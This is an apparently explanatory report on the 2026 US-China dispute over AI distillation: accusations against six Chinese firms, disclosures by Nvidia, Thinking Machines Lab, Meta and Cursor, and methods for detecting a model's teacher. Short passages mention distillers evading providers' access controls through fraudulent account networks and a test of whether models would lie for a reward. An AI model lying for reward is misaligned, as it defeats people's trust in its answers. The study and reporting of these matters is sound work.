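| DeepSeek | versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 | from late 2024 |
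| Moonshot | 18 models, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 and K3 | from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen's customer service and agent work | late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | M2 | not reported |
| StepFun | several Claude and GPT-5 versions | coding and agent work in Step 4 | late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning | by mid-2026 |

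The accusations are detailed enough for outsiders to test, and one entry already looks odd. SecureWorld and CyberScoop both connect the DeepSeek campaign to R1, but both include models that came out long after it. OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The agencies may have meant those versions, or the press summaries may have merged separate claims.

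Parts of the advisory also closely resemble Anthropic's February report. Both describe MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek asking a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The agencies also cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. On these points, Anthropic and the US government may not be independent sources. Other details, such as how StepFun shared accounts among employees, do not appear in Anthropic's report and must have come from somewhere else, perhaps other American companies or intelligence.

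The public could read the agencies' conclusions and a description of the methods, but none of the three press accounts mentioned released logs or datasets that would let an outsider confirm an entry in the table. American model providers could compare the entries with their own records. Discussing the agencies' advice that providers quietly degrade answers to suspected distillers, SecureWorld pointed out that signs of distillation, such as sudden heavy use, can also come from a large business customer or someone running benchmarks. Outsiders cannot tell how often the agencies or the companies confused such users with distillers.

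The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, but according to SecureWorld they offered no independent estimate of that cost.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign yet against Claude. Alibaba was not in Anthropic's February report, but by that account, its campaign would have exceeded MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

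### The replies

Responding to the advisory on 9 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for cooperation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Next Web pointed out that Mao did not address the allegations against any of the six companies or dispute the agencies' account of how the requests travelled. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

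None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, so the people best placed to refute particular entries have not publicly tried to. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing.

Moonshot is the main exception, because it had answered the July charge about K3. Reuters reported that the company denied building the model by distillation and credited proprietary innovations. This denial is broader than the one DW reported, but it does not rule out the use of another model's answers in the last stage of training. Moonshot could clarify this by saying whether K3's training data included any outputs from Claude or GPT.

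Chinese officials were reportedly more flexible in private. Reuters reported in November that US Commerce Department officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. This account comes only from the American side, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters. If the account is accurate, Chinese officials had accepted in principle the distinction Washington was drawing in public between ordinary and unlawful distillation.

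### Chinese papers that name American models

Reuters also looked for evidence in documents that Chinese researchers and companies had written. The earlier of its two reviews, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and found about two dozen more cases.

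Some of these are plain examples of training on an American model's text. Researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely on military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts. Two other examples are less relevant because Reuters did not identify an American teacher model. The National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences used it to fit target recognition onto tactical hardware. These cases show that the Chinese military uses distillation, but not that it copied an American model.

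The later review appeared on 17 November, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It covered more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. The examples with named teachers include:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
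- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, which helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

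The Alibaba paper is the strongest evidence against a flat Chinese denial, because Alibaba is one of the six companies in the advisory and its own researchers wrote that they had trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. But the paper does not confirm the advisory's charge, which concerns Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, or show what went into the Qwen models that Alibaba released. The dataset from Shanghai Jiao Tong is tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic described. Its makers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

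The reviews contain little about hidden access, but researchers are unlikely to publish how they evaded a company's controls. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distil American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two other sources, who were familiar with Chinese developers' operations, called it one factor among several.

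### Server logs and published reports

The commerce ministry could not easily have produced evidence like Anthropic's, because Chinese developers have no record of what Americans do with downloaded weights. The ministry also offered no logs of Americans' use of Chinese online services, and in September it relied on American developers' own reports.

Logs can show that a customer hid its identity and broke the terms of access, but the accuser has to infer that the customer trained a model on the answers. In a public technical report, a developer may state outright that it trained on another model's outputs, but it usually won't state whether it had permission. Washington therefore has better evidence of how Chinese companies obtained access than of what they did with the answers. If the reports are as the ministry described them, the ministry would have good evidence that US companies trained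 on the outputs of Chinese models, but no evidence of misconduct.

The American accusations are much more specific than the ministry's September claim. They name companies and models and give some quantities, but the public cannot check most of them. The ministry's claim is vague, but readers can check it without help from either government. The Reuters reviews are the closest equivalent on the American side because they also rely on what developers chose to write down. Developers in both countries publish only what they are willing to let others know, so these records show the minimum that took place.

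## What American developers disclose about using Chinese models

The chipmaker Nvidia has given the fullest account of any American company. On 11 August 2026, between the ministry's two statements, it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small open-weight model for AI agents. In the model card, Nvidia (2026) lists well over 100 synthetic datasets and names the models that generated most of them, including many Chinese models.

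### Nvidia's pre-training data

Nvidia trained Lightning in several stages. In pre-training, which comes first and uses the most data, the model learned to predict more than 20 trillion tokens of text, largely web pages and code. Nvidia lists 69 synthetic datasets for this stage and gives sizes for 30 of them. The table sorts the datasets by who made the models that generated them.

| Generating models | Datasets | Datasets with a size | Tokens (billions) | Share of disclosed tokens |
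|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese only | 43 | 18 | 529.8 | 33% |
| Chinese and other models together | 14 | 6 | 442.3 | 27% |
| Other models only | 12 | 6 | 641.7 | 40% |
| Total | 69 | 30 | about 1,614 | 100% |

Chinese models are a major source of Nvidia's synthetic text. They helped to generate 57 of the 69 datasets and produced at least 530 billion tokens, or up to 972 billion if they generated nearly all the text in the datasets that other models also helped to generate. Even the higher figure is less than 5% of the 20 trillion tokens in Nvidia's pre-training text.

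Most of this text is not what people usually mean when they accuse a company of distillation. The table below lists the largest entries, which make up 97% of the disclosed tokens. Nvidia does not label the kind of use, so the last column is inferred from the datasets' names, their source texts and Nvidia's descriptions of its collections.

| Text | Tokens (billions) | Generating model | Kind of use |
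|---|---|---|---|
| Code from web pages | 427.9 | Microsoft's phi-4 | cleaning documents |
| Web pages | 415.8 | Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-NeMo | rewriting documents |
| Translated web pages | 389.9 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | translating documents |
| Mathematics from web pages (two datasets) | 133.2 | phi-4 | cleaning documents |
| Rephrased mathematics | 73.0 | phi-4 | rewriting documents |
| Competition mathematics | 40.0 | DeepSeek-R1 | training on answers |
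| Fact-seeking text based on Wikipedia | 35.0 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | probably rewriting documents |
| Text based on selected web pages | 28.1 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | probably rewriting documents |
| Use of software tools | 26.2 | Qwen3-235B-A22B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | training on answers |

About 398 billion of the 530 billion tokens that came only from Chinese models are translations, including a smaller set of translated Wikipedia articles. Nvidia's model can learn Qwen's wording and command of the target language from this text, but little of its problem-solving ability.

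The same caution applies to the non-Chinese models. Microsoft's phi-4 appears to have cleaned up code and formulas already on web pages, and that work accounts for 561 billion of the non-Chinese group's 642 billion tokens. Excluding it leaves 81 billion, compared with 132 billion for the Chinese group after excluding translations, so Chinese models generated more of the text that involved some composition.

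The competition mathematics data is the clearest example of distillation in this stage. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1 to generate 40 billion tokens from published contest problems. That is evidently similar in scale to the billions of tokens mentioned in the US agencies' September advisory, though Nvidia openly took them from a single Chinese model.

All these totals are rough. Nvidia gives no size for 39 datasets, 33 of which involve a Chinese model. The missing amounts are probably large, because Nvidia puts its specialised synthetic collections at 660 billion tokens, and the datasets with published sizes account for at most about 243 billion of those. Some text may also be counted twice, for instance if Nvidia translated pages that a model had already rewritten.

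The sizes also don't show how often the model trained on each dataset. The collections that Nvidia describes as the model's foundation contain about 12 trillion tokens, well short of the 20 trillion used in training, so Nvidia must have repeated some text or added more from elsewhere. If it repeated the synthetic text most, Chinese models' output made up a larger share of the training data than the first table implies. Nvidia also used dozens of public datasets that it lists without saying which models, if any, generated them. At least one, WildChat-1M, contains conversations with a chatbot.

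### Nvidia's fine-tuning data

Chinese models had a much larger role in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. In its own words, Nvidia generated data for this stage by "distilling trajectories, solutions, and translations from strong teacher models". A trajectory is a record of the steps an agent takes through a task.

The card gives counts for these datasets without a unit, but they are presumably numbers of training examples. The next table groups the datasets that have a count by the models that generated their data. It excludes models that only filtered the data.

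| Generating models | Examples (millions) | Share where models are named |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese only | 10.4 | 50% |
| Chinese and other models together | 6.7 | 33% |
| Other models only | 3.5 | 17% |
| No model named | 2.3 | |

DeepSeek's models alone generated about 7.6 million of the examples that Nvidia kept after filtering, mostly in mathematics and programming. That is about fifty times the just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of. The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic counted every exchange.

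The other large entries come from several Chinese developers. Qwen generated 1.2 million examples in science and mathematics. Nvidia used Moonshot's Kimi K2 alongside gpt-oss for nearly three million science questions, but does not give the proportions. Z.AI's GLM-5 generated about 1.3 million examples of conversation, and another model, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, chose the best of four attempts for each. Its name suggests that it was a modified version of Qwen. The 25,992 examples of "identity data", presumably meant to teach the model how to describe itself, also came from two Qwen models.

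Nvidia names models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax, which are all of the six companies in the US advisory except StepFun. Readers who skip the tables could easily overlook these models, because Nvidia's description of post-training names only one example, the American gpt-oss-120b. Nvidia also used American models, including the closed GPT-5.5 for one dataset.

The post-training figures also have gaps. Nvidia gives no count for many datasets, including three that DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro generated. A set of about 708,000 examples of tool use may contain an earlier set of 470,000 with nearly the same name. Another dataset, with 860,000 examples, has Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss in its title, but its list of models includes only Goedel-Prover, a model for mathematical proofs. The table uses the models in the title. These problems are too small to change the overall result that Chinese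 models were involved in about five sixths of the examples with a named source.

Nvidia has disclosed a great deal of distillation from Chinese models under the broad definition. It does not report matching any Chinese model's probabilities, which the narrow definition requires.

Nvidia also did this work before the ministry's first statement. It gives September 2025 as the cutoff for the pre-training data and May 2026 for the post-training data. When the ministry said in July that American companies "have distilled" Chinese models, Nvidia had already done so, although it had not yet published the Lightning card. The pre-training collection is also part of Nvidia's earlier Nemotron 3 family, so Lightning is probably not the only Nvidia model trained on it.

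Other developers may also train on Chinese models' outputs by using Nvidia's data. Nvidia has released the final training data for Lightning under terms that allow others to train models on it, although most of the code, mathematics and multilingual data requires approval. An American developer who fine-tunes a model on these datasets is training on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen without running either model, and might not think to mention it.

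### Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up whose founders came largely from OpenAI, is the second American company to disclose the practice. It released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026, twelve days before the ministry's first statement.

Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It began post-training by fine-tuning the model on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". This is the first of the five uses, training on another model's answers. The company did not say how many examples it used, what they covered or which other models generated them.

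The company says this first round, which used Kimi's answers, took only a small fraction of the computing power. Most of the computing power went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and learned from the scores.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a teacher model contributes. Developers train on finished answers because it takes little computing power, since the teacher's developer has already done the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia, makes a similar point about Chinese models that learned from American ones, describing distillation as a way to turn an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem. If that fairly describes what Chinese companies gain from Claude, it also describes what Thinking Machines gained from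 Kimi.

Part of the reinforcement learning also relied on automated graders. One checked answers against a list of what a good response should contain, and another looked up each factual claim. Thinking Machines does not say which models did the grading, so it is unclear whether a Chinese model also served as a judge. The company says Inkling largely follows DeepSeek-V3 in how it divides work among specialised parts of the network. Using a published design is common and is not distillation, since it uses none of DeepSeek's outputs.

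Thinking Machines Lab mentions Kimi in its announcement but not in its more formal documents. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives only broad categories for the origin of the training data, one of which is data "synthetically generated or augmented". Its *Training Data Documentation* is vaguer. It describes the company's general practices and puts synthetic data under "internally generated data". That label may be literally correct if the company ran Kimi on its own machines, but few readers would guess that the category could include text from a Chinese model.

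### Reports about Meta

The evidence about Meta comes from the press. In *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech*, Wagner and Griffin (December 2025) reported that a new group at the company was distilling from rival models to train a model codenamed Avocado. They named Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, and cited people familiar with the matter who would not speak publicly about internal plans. Bloomberg first published the article as *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), and the Los Angeles Times reprinted it.

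If the report is right, Meta did what the ministry described, for a model it was considering keeping closed. But the report does not say how much of the training data came from Qwen or what Meta used it for. DIGITIMES's *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* adds that it was unclear which Qwen model was involved. It also replaces gpt-oss with OpenAI's "proprietary systems", which would be more serious, since gpt-oss and the other two models named in the original report can be downloaded by anyone.

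Meta has since talked openly about distillation, but only from its own models. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company trained its small Muse Glimmer models by distilling Muse Spark, its larger proprietary model. If Avocado became Muse Spark, Glimmer may have learned indirectly from Qwen, but the reports do not connect the two.

In an essay published with Glimmer, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended distillation on principle. Fortune (2026) quoted him as wanting to protect the idea that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He warned that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself in this respect. His argument is consistent with Meta distilling other developers' models, but also with Meta only wanting to keep the option, so the anonymous sources remain the only evidence about Qwen.

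### Products built on Chinese weights

Much of the public discussion is about American products built from a Chinese model's weights. A week before the ministry's July statement, Hsiao (2026) argued in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing went both ways, because prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. This is true, but fine-tuning a model's weights is not distillation.

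Cursor's coding models are the best-known case. The company launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, calling it "frontier-level" without mentioning a Chinese base model. Reports soon identified the base as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* quotes Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitting that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been "a miss". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership.

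The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now states that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training on a large body of text that was mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor also used a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether more pre-training on code improved results after reinforcement learning. That experiment helped Cursor design its training but put nothing from Qwen into the product.

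Cursor has stressed how much of the work was its own. Cursor employee Lee Robinson attributed roughly a quarter of the pre-training to the Kimi base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). For the next version, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's estimate that 85% of the computing budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning. These figures measure training effort and do not show what share of Composer's ability came from Kimi. Cursor would also have needed a base model from somewhere before it could begin its own training.

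Statistics on how widely developers build on Chinese weights have a similar limitation. Sequoia, citing the ATOM report on open models, says Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That figure is not limited to American developers. It also counts models rather than users, so a hobbyist's experiment presumably counts as much as a commercial product.

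Sequoia also writes that most American AI start-ups "seem to be using" Chinese open weights somewhere in their systems. It gives no source, and using a model can mean running it without training another model on its outputs. Its stronger claim is that Western laboratories are using Chinese models as teachers and sources of synthetic data, and it names one, Thinking Machines. Sequoia wants American developers of closed models to sell the right to train on their outputs, and its main argument is that laboratories now depend on Chinese teachers.

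The known cases differ both in what the company did and in how good the evidence is:

| Developer | Model | Chinese models used | Kind of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models | training on answers; translating and rewriting; judging | Nvidia's model card |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | training on answers | Thinking Machines Lab's announcement |
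| Meta | Avocado (codename) | Qwen, version unknown | distillation of an unspecified kind | unnamed people quoted by Wagner and Griffin |
| Cursor | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | fine-tuning its weights | *Composer 2 Technical Report* |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | fine-tuning its weights | The Decoder |

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four American companies best known for closed models, are not in the table. They publish far less about their training data than Nvidia does. The ministry has offered no evidence that any of them trained on a Chinese model's outputs, and the disclosures and press reports above contain none.

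xAI has one indirect connection to Chinese models through Cursor, which has built on Kimi. Cursor has announced that it will train a larger model with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing power, according to handyai in *Model Drop*. This does not mean that either company has trained on Kimi's answers or that the new model will start from Chinese weights.

A company's failure to disclose that it used a Chinese model is weak evidence that it didn't use one, as the companies in the table show. Inkling's model card does not disclose that Kimi was involved, and people who read only Cursor's launch post would have thought Composer 2 was entirely American. Meta has not published anything comparable to Nvidia's list, and only anonymous sources gave people outside the company reason to connect Avocado with Qwen. A closed developer that used a Chinese model to translate web pages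 could truthfully call the result "synthetic data".

A company's silence about its training data is equally weak evidence of guilt, because companies keep that data secret for many reasons, including competition and copyright lawsuits. The leading closed developers also have less need to train on Chinese models' outputs, since their own models are stronger at most tasks and they can distil those without permission. Nvidia's card lists these developers' own models as contributors to its training data, with OpenAI's and Google's as sources and Anthropic's Claude as a filter for one dataset.

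Closed developers might still have reasons to use Chinese models. Nvidia chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small and cheap model, to translate hundreds of billions of tokens, because price matters more than having the best model for a job that size. A closed developer could also take in Chinese outputs by accident, through public datasets or web pages where people have posted a chatbot's answers. These possibilities are not evidence that any closed developer has trained on Chinese outputs.

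### "Many" companies and "extensive" distillation

The ministry's September claim, that US companies' reports disclose extensive distillation, is better supported than its July claim. Nvidia's card fits that description closely, with more than 10 million fine-tuning examples from Chinese models alone. Thinking Machines also disclosed the practice, which is just enough to justify the plural "companies." But Thinking Machines did not say how much Kimi data it used and described the computing involved as small, so the evidence for "extensive" comes almost entirely from Nvidia.

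The evidence is thinner for China's July claim that "many" American companies train on Chinese models' outputs. Two companies have said that they did, and anonymous sources have said that a third did. Few people would call that "many" in an industry with thousands of companies. Cursor would be a fourth, but only under a looser definition that includes fine-tuning.

This count is a minimum. Microsoft, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also release open-weight models with technical documentation, and an entry like Nvidia's in any of their reports would raise the count. Microsoft (2026) published the July open letter defending distillation on its website, but the letter takes a position on policy and does not reveal what Microsoft trains on. Smaller companies that fine-tune models for their customers may never publish a report. Many developers already work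 with Qwen, so it would be surprising if only a handful of American companies had trained on its answers. The ministry's claim of "many" is therefore likely to be true, although the public record does not yet establish it.

The record is also skewed towards developers that are open about their work. Most of the evidence for the ministry's claim comes from Nvidia because it published a list of teacher models that almost no competitor matches. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose complaints began the dispute, have disclosed nothing similar. Their accusations concern Chinese companies' use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, while the ministry's reply has so far been documented only for other American companies.

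## What tests on finished models can show about their teachers

Nvidia named its teacher models, but most developers do not name theirs, so outsiders have to look for traces of teachers in the finished models. Nvidia's models are useful for trying out such tests because the results can be checked against the company's documents. In an August 2026 study for Cisco and VAIL, Chang and colleagues measured how closely Nvidia's Nemotron models resemble Alibaba's Qwen models.

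### Qwen's traces in Nvidia's models

Nvidia built some Nemotron models by fine-tuning Qwen and others by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, and it trained its own weights for the rest. Chang and colleagues sorted the models by documented starting point and compared them using two kinds of fingerprint, one based on weights and the other on behaviour.

Cisco's fingerprint combines five measurements of a model's weights into one similarity score, and the researchers used it on 184 models. VAIL runs each model on the same text and records its raw scores for the possible next tokens. From these scores it builds a simplified, linear version of the model's calculation. The fingerprint is the sizes of that version's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how it transforms its input). VAIL's catalogue covers 1,159 models.

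For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in each catalogue, 100 in VAIL's and 15 in Cisco's, and counted how many were Qwen models. Some would appear by chance, since Alibaba has released so many. The researchers therefore divided Qwen's average share of these neighbours by its share of the whole catalogue, and called the result enrichment. For the 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, VAIL's fingerprints gave:

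$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{Qwen's share of the neighbours}}{\text{Qwen's share of the catalogue}} = \frac{28.1\%}{14.9\%} \approx 1.89$$

A value of 1 would mean that Qwen models were as common among the neighbours as in the catalogue. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 2.24.

| Starting weights | Qwen share, VAIL (behaviour) | Enrichment, VAIL | Qwen share, Cisco (weights) | Enrichment, Cisco |
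|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 1.89 | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| Nvidia's own | 20.4% | 1.37 | 11.9% | 0.99 |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Both methods put the groups in the order one would expect from Nvidia's documents. The researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a clear ordering. It happened once for VAIL's data and never for Cisco's.

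Only the middle row of the table bears on distillation; the top row is about fine-tuning. Nvidia's own-weight models are no closer to Qwen than chance when Cisco compares weights, but they are closer when VAIL compares behaviour. Nvidia has disclosed training on Qwen's text, which would have this effect because it changes how a model behaves without giving it any of Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but say they cannot separate it from differences between the catalogues and methods, or from sampling variation. VAIL's catalogue includes only ten of these Nvidia models, with Qwen shares from 1% to 38%.

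The Llama row shows how the test could miss a teacher. Chang and colleagues point out that Nvidia may have trained these models on Qwen's text too, yet their neighbours include far fewer Qwen models than the catalogue average. If Nvidia did so, the starting weights affected the fingerprint much more than the training text did.

The researchers say their results are consistent with the documented lineage but do not prove it. Models can also resemble each other because they share an architecture, a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or training data. Several of the Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

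### Models that name the wrong maker

A much simpler test is to ask a model who it is. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July, the day after its release. With so few answers, the true rate could have been from about 17% to 69%. Three days later, K3 called itself Kimi in all ten answers to the same question, and Claude in none of 40 answers across several conditions. The researchers suspect Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. ignacyr (2026), in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, gives a rate of 15% for K3 but no source.

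K3 is not unusual. *Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models with 32 prompts in English and Chinese, and found that 38 identified themselves as a different model at least once. The highest rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which called itself ChatGPT, and 39% for Kimi K2.5, which introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". These rates include wrong names in reasoning traces as well as in answers. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a later survey of 190 models, found that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. An occasional wrong name is therefore very weak evidence about a model's teacher, but a rate as high as Kimi K2.5's needs explaining.

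American models make the same mistake. In the 102-model survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself correctly in English, but in Chinese it gave its name as ChatGPT and its developer as DeepSeek. The survey does not give an overall rate for Sonnet. ZenMux's *Data Explorer* shows that Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly 67% of the time in Chinese, its worst language, although models on average did best in simplified Chinese. The remaining third of Opus's answers did not necessarily name DeepSeek, since a model can also fail by naming nobody.

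Distillation can cause such mistakes. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed every answer that mentioned a model or laboratory and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The students often began to identify as GPT or Claude anyway. Deleting every mention of Claude from a model's training data may therefore not prevent it from claiming to be Claude.

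But a model can also learn a wrong name by accident, from web pages that contain chatbots' answers or articles about chatbots. One commenter on the 102-model survey wrote that some models trained on text from before 2022, and never taught a name, give their name as Siri or Alexa. Those models presumably weren't distilled from either assistant. Claude's mistakes in Chinese fit this explanation well, because Chinese web pages probably contain a lot of text by and about DeepSeek's models.

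Developers can also train a model to stop giving the wrong name, or to hide it, without removing anything else the model learned from a teacher. The LessWrong post on K3 describes separate tests by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a maker to avoid naming, he found that it was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's answers, he also got it to produce dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never use for themselves. These names appear in records of API calls and in public code and documentation, so Moonshot could have picked them up from either source.

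K3's answers do not prove that Moonshot distilled Claude, just as Sonnet's do not prove that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. The evidence against Anthropic is a few answers in Chinese. The case against Moonshot is stronger, because Kimi K2.5 often gave wrong names for itself in English, and Anthropic says it has records of Moonshot querying Claude on a large scale.

### Writing style and working habits

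A model's writing style is harder to correct than the name it gives itself. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models and asked five leading models which laboratory's model had written each text. The three most accurate were Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and described the same dry wit in them as in Claude's own texts.

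A model's style and the name it gives itself do not always match. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, even though K2.5 often gave a wrong name for itself. It attributed none of K3's texts to Moonshot, even though K3 stopped calling itself Claude within days.

The resemblance also depends on what researchers measure. When the LessWrong researchers tested whether models would lie for a reward, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, and K3 used them in 11%. K3 used dashes about as often as GPT-5.2, and Sonnet used none.

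*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares how models use software tools. Optional steps in a task are more revealing than compulsory ones, which every competent agent takes. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both tended to verify email addresses when the task did not require it. On tasks that both models completed correctly, their overlap in optional tool use was 0.66, compared with 0.20 for GPT-5 and Claude. On tasks that both got wrong, Kimi was slightly closer to GPT-5 than to Claude.

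These tests need only a model's output, so anyone can run them on closed American models. Desai and colleagues did, and their three best detectors attributed about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to the right company. This is only weak evidence against a Chinese teacher, because the detectors name well-known companies too often. When Fable 5.2 attributed a text to Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time, and when it attributed one to OpenAI, it was right 39% of the time. A closed model trained partly on Kimi's answers might still sound like its own maker's other models. If a company had used Qwen's outputs to train a model in translation or mathematics, that training might leave no trace in the model's op-eds.

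### Identifying a teacher from the student's probabilities

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can look for a particular teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much better a model predicts a candidate teacher's text than an earlier version of the same model does:

$$\text{score}(T) = \ell_R(y_T) - \ell_S(y_T)$$

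Here *y*ₜ is text written by the candidate teacher *T*, ℓ is the average loss per token, *S* is the model under test and *R* is the earlier version, used as a reference. If the loss on DeepSeek-R1's text is 1.2 for the earlier version and 0.9 for the later one, R1 scores 0.3. If the loss on Claude's text falls only from 1.1 to 1.0, Claude scores 0.1, so R1 is the likelier teacher. The subtraction is needed because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Without the subtraction, the method usually picked the wrong teacher.

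The researchers tested the method on 19 small student models they had fine-tuned, and it identified the right teacher out of four almost every time. In a separate trial, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also identified R1 among ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1.

The method has two serious weaknesses. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, accuracy on these seven models fell to zero. The method is also less reliable when nobody knows whether any of the candidates was a teacher. In tests on the researchers' own student models, it was right in only 60.5% of cases when they had not calibrated it on that teacher, compared with about 50% for guessing.

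Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, address the calibration problem by training comparison models, some on the teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. In a preliminary study with a small Qwen teacher, their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how to identify questions that were in a distilled model's training data, because the model answers them with tokens to which it assigns probabilities near 1. This could help show whether a developer used a known dataset, such as one of those Nvidia has released.

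Rawat and colleagues also tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and the highest-ranked candidate teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. This would support the ministry's claim against one of the companies that started the dispute, but the researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, rightly call the result highly uncertain. No recent earlier version of gpt-oss was available, so they had to use GPT-2 XL, a far older and very different model. R1 also shows signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss on o1's outputs, gpt-oss would resemble R1 without having learned from it. The method would probably rank o1 too low, because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces.

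### Watermarks and Bessent's claim

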